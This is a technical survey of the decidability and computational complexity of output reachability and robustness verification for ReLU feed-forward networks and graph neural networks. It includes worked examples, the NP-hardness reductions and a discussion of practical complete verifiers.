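# Decidability and complexity of output reachability for neural networks on inputs of variable size

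## What output reachability asks and what it means to decide it

Output reachability is the question of whether some permitted input makes a neural network produce an output in a given set. For example, a network might read a graph of red and blue nodes and accept or reject each node, and we could ask whether it ever accepts a red node with more than three blue neighbours. If its designers want it to reject all such nodes, accepting one is a fault, which running the network on many graphs may reveal. Testing cannot show that the network has no such fault, because infinitely many graphs contain a red node with four blue neighbours and the rest of the graph may affect whether the network accepts that node. Researchers in formal verification therefore look for an algorithm that covers all of these graphs at once. Such an algorithm exists for only some kinds of network, and the time and memory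 it needs vary enormously.

### Networks with a fixed number of inputs

The simplest version of the question has no graph in it. A feed-forward network takes n numbers, passes them through a series of layers and returns m numbers. Each unit in a layer computes

y = σ(c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ + b)

where x₁, …, xₖ are the outputs of the previous layer, the weights c₁, …, cₖ and the bias b are rational constants, and σ is the activation function. The usual choice for σ is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero.

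A specification is a condition that picks out a set of vectors. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use the standard form, a list of linear inequalities with rational constants that must all hold, such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 5 and x₁ ≥ 0. An equation can be written as two inequalities in opposite directions. An instance of output reachability is a triple (N, φ, ψ) of a network, an input specification and an output specification. The answer is yes if there is a real vector x, called a witness, such that x satisfies φ and N(x) satisfies ψ.

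For example, let N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At most one of the two terms is positive, so N computes the distance |x₁ − x₂|. Let φ require both inputs to lie between 0 and 1. With the output specification y ≥ 1, the answer is yes, and running the network once on the witness (1, 0) proves it. With y ≥ 3/2, the answer is no, since two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart. Proving this requires an argument about the whole square of inputs, and finding such arguments automatically is most of a verifier's work.

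### Robustness is the complement of reachability

In practice people more often want a guarantee that every allowed input gives an allowed output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, call this an adversarial robustness property and also write it as a triple. Many papers on robustness use the term more narrowly, for the special case in which the inputs allowed by φ are a single point or graph and slightly changed versions of it.

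Robustness and reachability can each be decided by deciding the other. Let ψ̄ be the condition that holds exactly where ψ fails. The robustness property (N, φ, ψ) fails if and only if some allowed input gives an output satisfying ψ̄, that is, if and only if the answer to the reachability question (N, φ, ψ̄) is yes. An algorithm for either problem therefore solves the other if we complement the output specification and flip the answer. In the example above, the output always stays below 3/2 because y ≥ 3/2 is unreachable. Decidability and impossibility results for either problem also carry over to the other, provided the output specifications are complemented too. Sälzer and Lange state the equivalence as a lemma and describe it as folklore.

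That proviso matters a little, because the complement of a list of inequalities is usually not a list of inequalities. Suppose a classifier returns three scores and class 1 should always score highest, meaning y₁ > y₂ and y₁ > y₃. The complement is "y₁ ≤ y₂ or y₁ ≤ y₃". The standard form does not allow "or", but a verifier can solve two reachability problems, one for each inequality, and report robustness if both answers are no.

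Working tools use the same relation. The verifier in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) writes each layer's computation as a set of constraints, adds constraints that describe a counterexample, and reports "robust" exactly when the constraints together have no solution. If the constraints for the first few layers already contradict each other, adding those for later layers cannot create a solution, so the verifier can report "robust" early.

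### Networks that read graphs

A neural network built for graphs with three nodes cannot take a graph with a thousand. One could write a graph's edge table into a long input vector, but *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2026) gives two reasons against this. Graphs can be arbitrarily large, and listing the same graph's nodes in another order would produce a different vector and perhaps a different answer. A graph neural network (GNN) avoids both problems by running the same small computation at every node.

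The input is a finite graph in which every node v carries a vector of numbers, its label x₀(v). Layer i replaces the vector at each node by

xᵢ(v) = Nᵢ( xᵢ₋₁(v), Σ xᵢ₋₁(u) )

where the sum runs over all neighbours u of v, and Nᵢ, the combining network, is an ordinary feed-forward network. A node therefore sees its own vector and the total of its neighbours' vectors, but not which neighbour contributed what. Much of the literature, including Sälzer and Lange, uses the name message-passing neural network for this model. A common simple choice for the combining network is a single layer, ReLU(A·own + B·sum + b), with matrices A and B and a bias vector b.

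After the last layer k, a feed-forward network R produces the output. A node classifier returns R(xₖ(v)) for one chosen node v. A graph classifier adds up the vectors of all nodes and returns R(Σ xₖ(v)), one output for the whole graph.

Schwarzentruber works through a small example on a directed graph with three nodes u, v and w, labelled 0, 1 and 1. Node u points to v and w, v points to w, and w points to u. Each layer combines a node's own value (own) with the sum of the values of the nodes it points to (sum). The first layer computes ReLU(−3·own + 2·sum) and the second computes ReLU(own + sum).

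| Node | Label | Sum | −3·own + 2·sum | After layer 1 | New sum | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 |
| v | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the network accepts whenever the final value is at least 1, then as a node classifier it accepts u and w and rejects v. As a graph classifier it adds 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and accepts the graph. The value of w was 0 after layer 1, and layer 2 carried the 4 over from u. In a node classifier with k layers and neighbour sums, the output at a node depends only on nodes at most k steps away, whereas the total in a graph classifier depends on every node.

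Whether a problem concerns graph classifiers or node classifiers has a large effect on verification, and short summaries tend to omit this distinction. Sälzer and Lange's undecidability result concerns graph classifiers, and its proof still works when no node has more than four neighbours. Their decidability result concerns node classifiers. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes these findings only as undecidability when connectivity is unbounded and decidability when every node has a bounded number of neighbours. However, a bound on neighbours does not by itself determine whether a problem is decidable.

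For a GNN, the input specification φ describes a set of graphs, or of graphs with a chosen node. For example, it might require that no node has more than four neighbours and that every label within two steps of the chosen node satisfies certain linear inequalities. The output specification is a condition on vectors, as before. In every case, an algorithm must be able to check whether a given graph satisfies φ, because otherwise verification is impossible for reasons unrelated to the network.

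The least restrictive question of this kind places no condition on the input except the form of the labels. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) considers coloured graphs, in which each label is a vector of zeros and ones that records which colours the node has. It defines a GNN as satisfiable if the network accepts some node of some coloured graph. The network accepts a node if the first entry of the node's final vector is at least 1/2, though other thresholds would work equally well. The paper also studies a variant, universal satisfiability, which requires a graph in which the network accepts every node.

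Satisfiability can also account for some input conditions, because a GNN can compute them itself. One example is the earlier condition that a node is red and has more than three blue neighbours. Truncated ReLU, defined as min(1, max(0, x)), cuts values off at 0 and 1. If B is the number of blue neighbours, let h be the truncated ReLU of B − 3, which is 1 when B is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Let r be 1 for a red node and 0 for any other. The truncated ReLU of r + h − 1 is then 1 exactly when both parts of the condition hold. If the network under test also uses truncated ReLU and outputs only 0 or 1, combining its output with the condition in the same way gives a larger GNN. This GNN is satisfiable if and only if the original one can accept a red node with more than three blue neighbours.

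### Deciding the question

A complete verifier for a class of instances is an algorithm that, given any instance in the class, stops and correctly answers yes or no. If such a verifier exists, the problem is decidable for that class.

A problem is semi-decidable when an algorithm confirms every yes but may fail to stop on a no. Semi-decidability is often easy to show. For satisfiability on coloured graphs, an algorithm can list all coloured graphs in order of size, run the network on each node of each graph, and stop at the first acceptance. If the network accepts anything, the algorithm will eventually find it. If the network accepts nothing, the algorithm runs forever, and an observer can never tell whether no witness exists or the algorithm has yet to find one.

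When labels are arbitrary real numbers, no algorithm can list all the labelled graphs, but one can still list the unlabelled graphs. On a graph with fixed nodes and edges, a ReLU GNN is a large feed-forward network whose inputs are the labels, and complete verifiers exist for feed-forward ReLU networks with linear specifications. Reachability therefore remains semi-decidable for these specifications, since checking the graphs one by one will eventually find a witness if there is one. Confirming that a network is safe, meaning that no witness exists, is the more useful half of the task. If such a problem is undecidable, no algorithm can do this for every safe network, because running it alongside the search for witnesses would decide the problem.

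A class of instances is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every instance in it correctly. A single fixed triple (N, φ, ψ) is always decidable, because its answer is either yes or no, and a program that just prints the right answer exists even if nobody knows which answer that is. Many triples in an undecidable class may be easy, and an engineer may well prove a particular network safe. Because these results concern whole classes, an undecidability result is stronger when its class is smaller, and a decidability result is stronger when its class is larger.

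Proofs that no algorithm exists for a problem nearly always use a reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. An algorithm for B would therefore also solve A, so if A is undecidable, B is too. For example, Sälzer and Lange consider the problem of whether a given graph classifier N outputs 0 on some graph. Each instance of this problem is a reachability triple with N as the network, no restriction on the graph, and y = 0 as the output specification. They show that no algorithm solves this problem, so no algorithm solves reachability for graph classifiers either.

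For decidable problems the remaining matter is cost, which one measures against the length of the written-out instance, that is, the network with all its weights and the specifications. Three complexity classes matter here:

- NP contains the problems that a nondeterministic algorithm solves in polynomial time. Equivalently, every yes has a short certificate that an ordinary algorithm can check in polynomial time.
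- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a theorem of Savitch, allowing nondeterministic guesses does not enlarge this class.
- NEXP contains the problems that a nondeterministic algorithm solves in exponential time, so certificates may be exponentially long.

Each class contains the one before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. For instance, reachability for ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs is NP-complete. Researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem, and most expect that none exists. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. These results concern the worst case, and a solver may still be fast on the networks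 people build in practice.

An NP certificate must be short, but a real number can have infinitely many digits. An obvious certificate for reachability is the witness itself, where an algorithm guesses x, runs the network on it and checks the output. Sälzer and Lange point out that an earlier NP proof by Katz and colleagues used this certificate without showing that a witness with few enough digits always exists. Without such a bound, an algorithm cannot carry out the guessing step.

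Taking the complement of a problem doesn't change whether it is decidable, but it may change its complexity class. A witness certifies that an output is reachable, and so that robustness fails. Where reachability is NP-complete, robustness is therefore complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. No equally short certificate is known for showing that robustness holds. The complement of a problem in PSPACE is also in PSPACE, because an algorithm that always stops within its memory limit can flip its answer.

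### Exact arithmetic and the choice of activation

Unless a result names a number format, this report assumes exact arithmetic, with rational weights, rational or real labels and inputs, and no rounding. Deployed networks do round, because they store each number in a fixed number of bits. Rounding can move an output across a threshold, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for its quantised copy. If the number of inputs is fixed, quantisation makes reachability trivially decidable, because there are only finitely many combinations of input values to try, though far too many to try in practice. If the input can be a graph of any size, there are still infinitely many possible inputs, so quantisation alone does not settle whether reachability is decidable.

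The known procedures rely on ReLU being piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight pieces. For networks that also use smooth activations such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verification is decidable if and only if there is an algorithm that decides every first-order statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The existence of such an algorithm is an open problem in logic, so nobody knows whether a complete verifier is possible for these networks, even when the number of inputs is fixed.

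## Fixed-size inputs: deciding reachability case by case

For a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs, a complete verifier can work by splitting the question into cases. A unit with weighted sum z is active and returns z if z is positive, and is inactive and returns 0 if z is negative. Each case fixes which units are active, which makes every equation in the network linear. Linear programming can then check whether some input meets all the conditions for that case.

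### One linear program per case

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, set out the procedure in its simplest form. They introduce a variable y for the output of each unit and replace the equation y = ReLU(z) by one of two sets of linear conditions:

- if the unit is active, z ≥ 0 and y = z
- if the unit is inactive, z ≤ 0 and y = 0

These conditions and the inequalities in φ and ψ form a linear program. Polynomial-time algorithms either find a solution to such a program or establish that it has none. A network with r ReLUs gives 2^r programs, one for each choice of active ReLUs.

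The output set is reachable exactly when at least one of these programs has a solution. A solution assigns to every unit the value that the unit would compute, so the input part of the solution is a witness. Conversely, if a witness exists, running the network on it shows which units are active, and the values from that run solve the corresponding program. A unit with z = 0 can be treated as either active or inactive, because both cases give y = 0.

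For example, we can ask whether the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) can output at least 3/4 when both inputs are between 0 and 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The two ReLUs give four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Condition on the inputs | Output y | Is y ≥ 3/4 possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 | 0 | no |
| active | inactive | x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ = 2x₁ − 1 | yes, if x₁ ≥ 7/8 |
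| inactive | active | x₂ ≥ x₁ | x₂ − x₁ = 1 − 2x₁ | yes, if x₁ ≤ 1/8 |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 | 0 | no |

The case with only the first unit active gives the witness (7/8, 1/8), on which the network returns ReLU(3/4) + ReLU(−3/4) = 3/4, so an algorithm could stop there. If we ask for y ≥ 3/2 instead, the same case requires x₁ ≥ 5/4 and its mirror image requires x₁ ≤ −1/4. Both conditions put x₁ outside the permitted range, so all four programs have no solution and the answer is no.

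### Why the problem is in NP

Trying every case takes exponential time, but a single feasible case is enough to prove reachability. A certificate can specify that case with one bit per ReLU and no real numbers. Given these bits, a checker can build the corresponding linear program and solve it in polynomial time, so reachability is in NP.

The argument also shows that the witness itself, the more obvious choice, can serve as a certificate. A linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution always has one whose length in digits is polynomial in the length of the program, so every reachable instance has a short rational witness. Sälzer and Lange derive this as a corollary in the longer 2022 version of their paper, supplying the bound that Katz and colleagues had left out.

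If the number of ReLUs is at most some constant, the number of programs to solve is also bounded by a constant, so the procedure runs in polynomial time. The network may still have any number of inputs, outputs and purely linear units. The number of cases grows from 1,024 with 10 ReLUs to about 2 × 10^90 with 300.

Several extensions leave the problem in NP. The same argument works for any piecewise linear activation, such as truncated ReLU with its three pieces, if the certificate names the piece on which each unit operates. An activation that jumps at a breakpoint leads to strict inequalities. Linear programming can handle these too if one replaces a < b by a + t ≤ b, maximizes t and checks that the maximum is positive. Sälzer and Lange add that convolutional and pooling layers, which are common in image classifiers, also consist of piecewise linear units, so reachability for those networks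 is NP-complete as well.

Specifications may also contain "or" and "not". One can push every "not" inwards until it only reverses an inequality, and the certificate then records which side of each "or" holds. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* instead builds the output specification into the network. The conditions a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 both hold exactly when −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0, so two ReLUs can compute an "and". For a negated condition, a < 0, it adds an input e with 0 < e ≤ 1 and tests whether −e − a ≥ 0. The enlarged network has a single output, and the question becomes whether that output can be at least 0. The number of extra units grows in proportion to the length of the specification.

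### NP-hardness with one hidden layer

Being in NP doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, but a reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, is evidence against one. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause.

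Sälzer and Lange turn a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with n inputs and one hidden layer. The input specification requires every xᵢ to lie between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The network computes

y = Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. The number sⱼ adds up the three literals of clause j, counting xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. Since |xᵢ − 1/2| equals ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ), the hidden layer needs 2n + m ReLUs. The output specification is y = n/2.

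Each of the n distances |xᵢ − 1/2| is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. The clause terms can only reduce the total. So y never exceeds n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause term is 0. When the inputs are zeros and ones, sⱼ is simply the number of true literals in clause j. The clause term is then 0 if at least one literal is true, and 1 if all three are false. An input with y = n/2 is therefore the same thing as a satisfying assignment, and anyone who could decide reachability in polynomial time could also decide 3SAT. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two cases of the clause term, but the formula is correct.)

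For the single clause "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", n = 3 and the target is 3/2. The clause term is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which simplifies to ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of distances from 1/2 | Clause term | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0), clause false | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1, 0), clause true | 3/2 | 0 | 3/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), no assignment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why the distances are necessary. When every input is 1/2, the clause term is zero for any clause, so without the first sum every formula would count as satisfiable.

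### The flaw in the 2017 proof

The hardness proof that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, in the paper that introduced their verifier Reluplex, had this gap. To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, they attached a small network that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small constant ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. This holds for every x between 0 and 1, so the check excludes nothing. Katz and colleagues claimed that it holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 2ε gives 0. In the reduction as Sälzer and Lange reconstruct it, setting all inputs to 1/2 therefore passes every test for any formula.

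Their repair uses |x − 1/2| − 1/2 instead, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Nobody had doubted the theorem itself, but Katz and colleagues also fixed the hardness proof, in a different way, in a 2021 extended version. According to Sälzer and Lange, that version still lacked the bound on the length of witnesses.

Reachability remains NP-hard under much tighter restrictions. Sälzer and Lange prove this for each of the following classes, and only the last needs specifications with inequalities that involve more than one variable:

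- networks with a single hidden layer and a single output
- networks in which each ReLU receives only one input with a non-zero weight, provided that linear units are also available
- networks made only of ReLUs in which each unit receives at most two inputs with non-zero weights
- networks whose weights and biases all come from {−c, 0, d}, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d
- networks whose weights and biases are all −c or c, for any fixed positive rational number c

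Linear units are easy to replace with ReLUs, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The restrictions on weights answer the objection that the reduction depends on special values such as 1/2, which training would be unlikely to produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues against the related hope that slightly perturbing the weights would make hard instances easy.

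### Networks with few inputs

The 3SAT reduction needs one input for every variable, so it does not show whether networks with few inputs are easier. To some extent they are, because most combinations of active and inactive units never occur. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane. Ten such units give ten lines, which cut the plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 cases need checking. In the worked example, both units switch along the same line, x₁ = x₂, so two cases would have been enough.

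Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend this idea to deeper networks. Let d be the number of inputs, h the number of hidden layers and n the largest number of units in a hidden layer. The first layer divides the input space into at most about n^d regions. Within each region the first layer is linear, so the second layer's units again switch along flat boundaries and cut the region into at most about n^d smaller ones. After h layers there are at most about n^(hd) regions. The algorithm lists them and solves linear programs on each. Its running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the instance size N. With five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units each, the bound is about 10^20 regions, compared with roughly 10^60 combinations of active units.

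For constant d and h this is polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both. An algorithm that takes f(d) times a fixed power of N, for some function f, would be preferable because it could handle very large networks as long as d stays small. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. A W[1]-hard problem presumably has none, much as an NP-hard problem presumably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

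Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard, with d as the parameter, for networks with one hidden layer, even if the question is only whether any input gives a positive output. With h hidden layers the problem is W[h]-hard, which is presumably harder still. They also prove a lower bound under the exponential time hypothesis, the widely believed assumption that 3SAT with n variables requires time exponential in n. For any constant number of layers, no algorithm can have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than linearly in d. Under this assumption, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

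Their proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains a clique with exactly one node of each colour. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. The network has one input per colour, so d = k however large the graph is. Each node has its own whole number as a code. The codes come from a Sidon set, in which every pair of members has a different sum, so each sum identifies a single pair of nodes. For each colour, the network adds a narrow spike of height 1 around the code of every node of that colour. For each pair of colours, it adds a spike of height 1 wherever the two inputs add up to the sum of the codes of two joined nodes.

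Suppose there are two colours, with red nodes coded 1 and 2 and blue nodes coded 4 and 8. The only edge joins red 2 to blue 4, so its code is 6. On the input (2, 4), each colour spike contributes 1, and the edge spike contributes another 1 because the inputs add up to 6, for a total of 3. On (1, 4), the sum is 5, which is not the code of any edge, so the total is 2. With k colours, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. A threshold between these values turns the clique problem into a reachability problem.

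Froese and colleagues show that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the depth may grow. Their construction packs k numbers into one input as its digits in some base, and the early layers extract them one at a time. In base 10, a layer can count how many of the thresholds 10, 20, …, 90 the input 37 reaches, which gives 3, and subtract 30 to leave 7. The remaining layers use the digits to check a logical formula. Reachability is therefore solvable in polynomial time when both depth and input dimension are constants, and NP-hard when either one may grow.

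Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any constant factor is also NP-hard, and W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d.

### Robustness and equivalence

Case splitting also decides several practical questions about networks. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, studies three kinds of robustness around a given input x̄. Classification robustness means that every input within distance ε of x̄ receives the same class. Standard robustness means that the output stays within some distance δ of N(x̄). Lipschitz robustness means that the output moves at most L times as far as the input does.

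For piecewise linear activations, Wurm proves that all three problems are in coNP when distance is measured as either the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates or the largest such difference. A certificate of failure specifies the active piece of each unit and one violated condition, such as a class that scores higher than the correct one. Checking it again requires only solving a linear program. If the network has no non-linear units, all these problems can be solved in polynomial time.

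Wurm's proof requires a distance for which the points within ε of x̄ form a set with flat sides. Euclidean distance gives a round ball, whose description contains squares, so the proof no longer applies. Wurm associates the general case with the existential theory of the reals, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. However, not every Euclidean problem is necessarily harder. For classification robustness, each case involves finding the point nearest to x̄ in a region with flat sides, which convex quadratic programming can do in polynomial time. Wurm also shows that for ReLU networks, classification and standard robustness are at least as hard with Euclidean balls as with flat-sided ones.

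Wurm's argument also applies to network equivalence, the question of whether two networks compute the same function. An engineer might ask this after replacing a network with a smaller one. A certificate that two networks differ consists of the active pieces in both networks and an output on which they disagree, so equivalence is in coNP. It is also coNP-hard, because Froese and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network ever returns anything other than 0, which is the same as deciding whether it differs from a network that always returns 0.

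### Activations that are not piecewise linear

A curved activation cannot be split into finitely many linear cases. For polynomial activations, such as squaring, one can still use Tarski's algorithm, which decides every first-order statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. The statement "there are inputs x and unit values y that satisfy φ, ψ and the equation of every unit" has this form. ReLU can also be expressed this way, since y = ReLU(z) means that either z > 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. This gives a complete verifier for networks that mix polynomial and piecewise linear units, and it can also handle Euclidean balls.

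Witnesses may now be irrational. If N(x) = x² and the output specification is y = 2, the only witnesses are √2 and −√2, so a search through fractions would never find one. Tarski's method avoids this problem by working with the equations themselves. Later algorithms need only polynomial memory to decide statements that, like reachability, only assert that certain numbers exist.

The sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and the hyperbolic tangent involve the exponential function, which addition and multiplication alone cannot define. If exponentials are allowed, we can write y = σ(x) as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and the hyperbolic tangent works the same way. An algorithm for the real numbers with exponentiation would therefore give a complete verifier for these networks. Whether such an algorithm exists is the open problem mentioned earlier, which Tarski posed in the 1950s. The answer could be no, since the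 theory is known to become undecidable if the sine function and a few constants are also added.

The converse, that a complete verifier would solve Tarski's problem, is the harder half of the theorem in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. It requires a further activation, NLReLU, defined as τ(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The proof first expresses the natural logarithm through activations. For x ≥ 1, ln(x) is τ(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1,

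ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + τ(x)

because σ⁻¹(x) = ln(x) − ln(1 − x), 2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x) and τ(x) = ln(1 + x). A verification query can use an inverse such as a = σ⁻¹(x) by introducing a new value a and requiring σ(a) = x. Logarithms then give multiplication, since ln(a·b) = ln(a) + ln(b) for positive a and b.

The remaining obstacle is that a reachability question is only about whether certain numbers exist, whereas Tarski's problem also includes statements that alternate between "for all" and "there exists". The proof uses a result of Macintyre and Wilkie about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). When this function replaces the full exponential, an algorithm can rewrite every statement as one that only asserts existence. Deciding those statements would be enough to solve Tarski's problem.

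NLReLU is uncommon in practice, and the paper leaves open whether its result holds without it. For networks that use only ReLU, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, a solution to Tarski's problem would give a complete verifier, but nobody has shown the converse. Such a verifier might therefore exist even if Tarski's problem is undecidable.

Two restricted versions are easier. Ivanov and colleagues showed that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. The other version asks whether some input in the unit cube gives an output of at least −ε instead of at least 0, and this is NP-complete for a broad class of activations that includes ReLU and sigmoid. If an algorithm for this version answers no, then no output reaches 0. If it answers yes, this may be a false alarm, because the largest output might lie just below 0. Someone who only wants to certify safety can reasonably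 accept such false alarms, provided that the network is safe by more than ε.

### Complete verifiers in practice

Practical tools are designed to avoid most of the 2^r cases, for example by computing bounds on each unit's sum from the bounds on the inputs. If a unit's sum can never be negative, the unit is always active and needs no split. In the worked example, restricting x₁ to values above 3/4 and x₂ to values below 1/4 would fix both units and leave a single linear program.

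Bounds alone are often too loose. On the whole unit square, each sum in the example lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns at most 1 and the computed bound on y is 2. This bound doesn't exclude y ≥ 3/2, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting on the first unit does exclude it. If the first unit is active, then x₁ ≥ x₂, so the second unit returns 0 and y is at most 1. If it is inactive, only the second unit can contribute, and y is again at most 1. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound, and it remains complete because the tool can always split further when the bounds are inconclusive.

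Another approach translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and uses a general solver to do the splitting. In the translation Sälzer and Lange describe, each ReLU has a variable that is 0 if the unit is active and 1 if it is inactive, and large constants switch the matching inequalities on and off. The constants must exceed every value that the unit's sum can take, so in general the method works only if the input specification bounds every input.

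The main public comparison of such tools is the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 participating teams and 25 benchmarks, 16 regular and 9 extended. All tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, held in Lisbon in 2026. The competition again compared tools for speed and for the size of problem they can handle. Networks and specifications were in standard formats, and the organisers ran every tool themselves.

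Deciding reachability can take far more computation for one network than for another with the same number of ReLUs, depending on how many ReLUs the bounds fix as active or inactive before any case splitting. If a tool reaches its time limit, it has not proved the output reachable or unreachable, even if its algorithm would eventually have terminated.

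## Graphs with a limit on the number of nodes

If the input specification only allows graphs with at most n nodes, reachability for a GNN reduces to finitely many reachability problems for feed-forward networks. There are finitely many ways to connect up to n nodes, and once the edges are fixed, the GNN is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the numbers in the labels.

### Unrolling a GNN on a fixed graph

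If the graph has n nodes and each label contains d numbers, the unrolled network has n·d inputs. Its first stage has one copy of the combining network N₁ for each node. The copy for node v receives v's label and the sum of its neighbours' labels. Addition is linear, so the sum only requires a connection of weight 1 from each neighbour. The outputs go to n copies of N₂, connected in the same pattern, and so on through all k layers. The output network R then takes as input either the chosen node's vector or the sum of all nodes' vectors.

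If each combining network has r ReLUs, the unrolled network has k·n·r ReLUs, plus those in R. For example, three layers with r = 32 on an 18-node graph give 1,728 ReLUs, plus those in R. The case splitting from the previous section then decides reachability for that graph.

One example is a graph classifier with a single layer, ReLU(own − sum), that outputs the total over all nodes. Each label is one number between 0 and 1. With at most two nodes, there are three graphs to check.

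| Graph | Unrolled network | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| one node | ReLU(x₁) | 1 |
| two nodes, no edge | ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 2 |
| two nodes joined by an edge | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 1 |

The last row uses the network from the earlier examples that computes |x₁ − x₂|. The output specification y ≥ 3/2 is therefore unreachable if n = 1 but reachable if n = 2, for example by a graph with two unconnected nodes labelled 1.

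Unrolling also works for GNNs that take the mean or the maximum over neighbours instead of the sum. On a fixed graph, the mean is the sum divided by a constant, and ReLUs can compute a maximum because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features and Uncertain Graph Structure* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) mentions earlier work that used unrolling to verify GNNs for job schedulers when the labels are uncertain.

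### Treating edges as variables

Unrolling every graph separately quickly becomes impractical as the number of nodes grows. Ten nodes form 45 pairs, and each pair may or may not have an edge, so there are 2^45 undirected graphs, or about 35 trillion. A verifier that handled a million of them per second would need more than a year. Since node order doesn't affect what a GNN computes for each node or for the whole graph, the verifier could check just one graph from each group that differs only in that order. This would reduce the number of ten-node graphs to about 12 million, but with 20 nodes, more than 10^38 graphs would remain.

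Practical tools therefore put all the graphs into one constraint problem. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, give each possible edge from u to v a variable e that is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. Node u then contributes e·x to the sum at v, where x is its current value. This product of two variables is not linear, but if x always lies between known bounds l and h, a new variable z can replace the product under four linear conditions:

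l·e ≤ z ≤ h·e

x − h·(1 − e) ≤ z ≤ x − l·(1 − e)

If e = 1, the second line forces z = x. If e = 0, the first line forces z = 0. The ReLUs get 0/1 variables as in the mixed-integer translation for feed-forward networks. For ten nodes, this encoding uses 45 edge variables instead of 2^45 separate networks. The worst case is still exponential, but a solver can often exclude many graphs at once after fixing a few edges.

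For a node classifier that sums over neighbours, one problem with n nodes also covers all smaller graphs if the input specification permits extra isolated nodes, because adding them doesn't change the output at the chosen node. In a graph classifier, isolated nodes contribute to the total, so a verifier has to solve one problem for each size or add variables that indicate which nodes exist.

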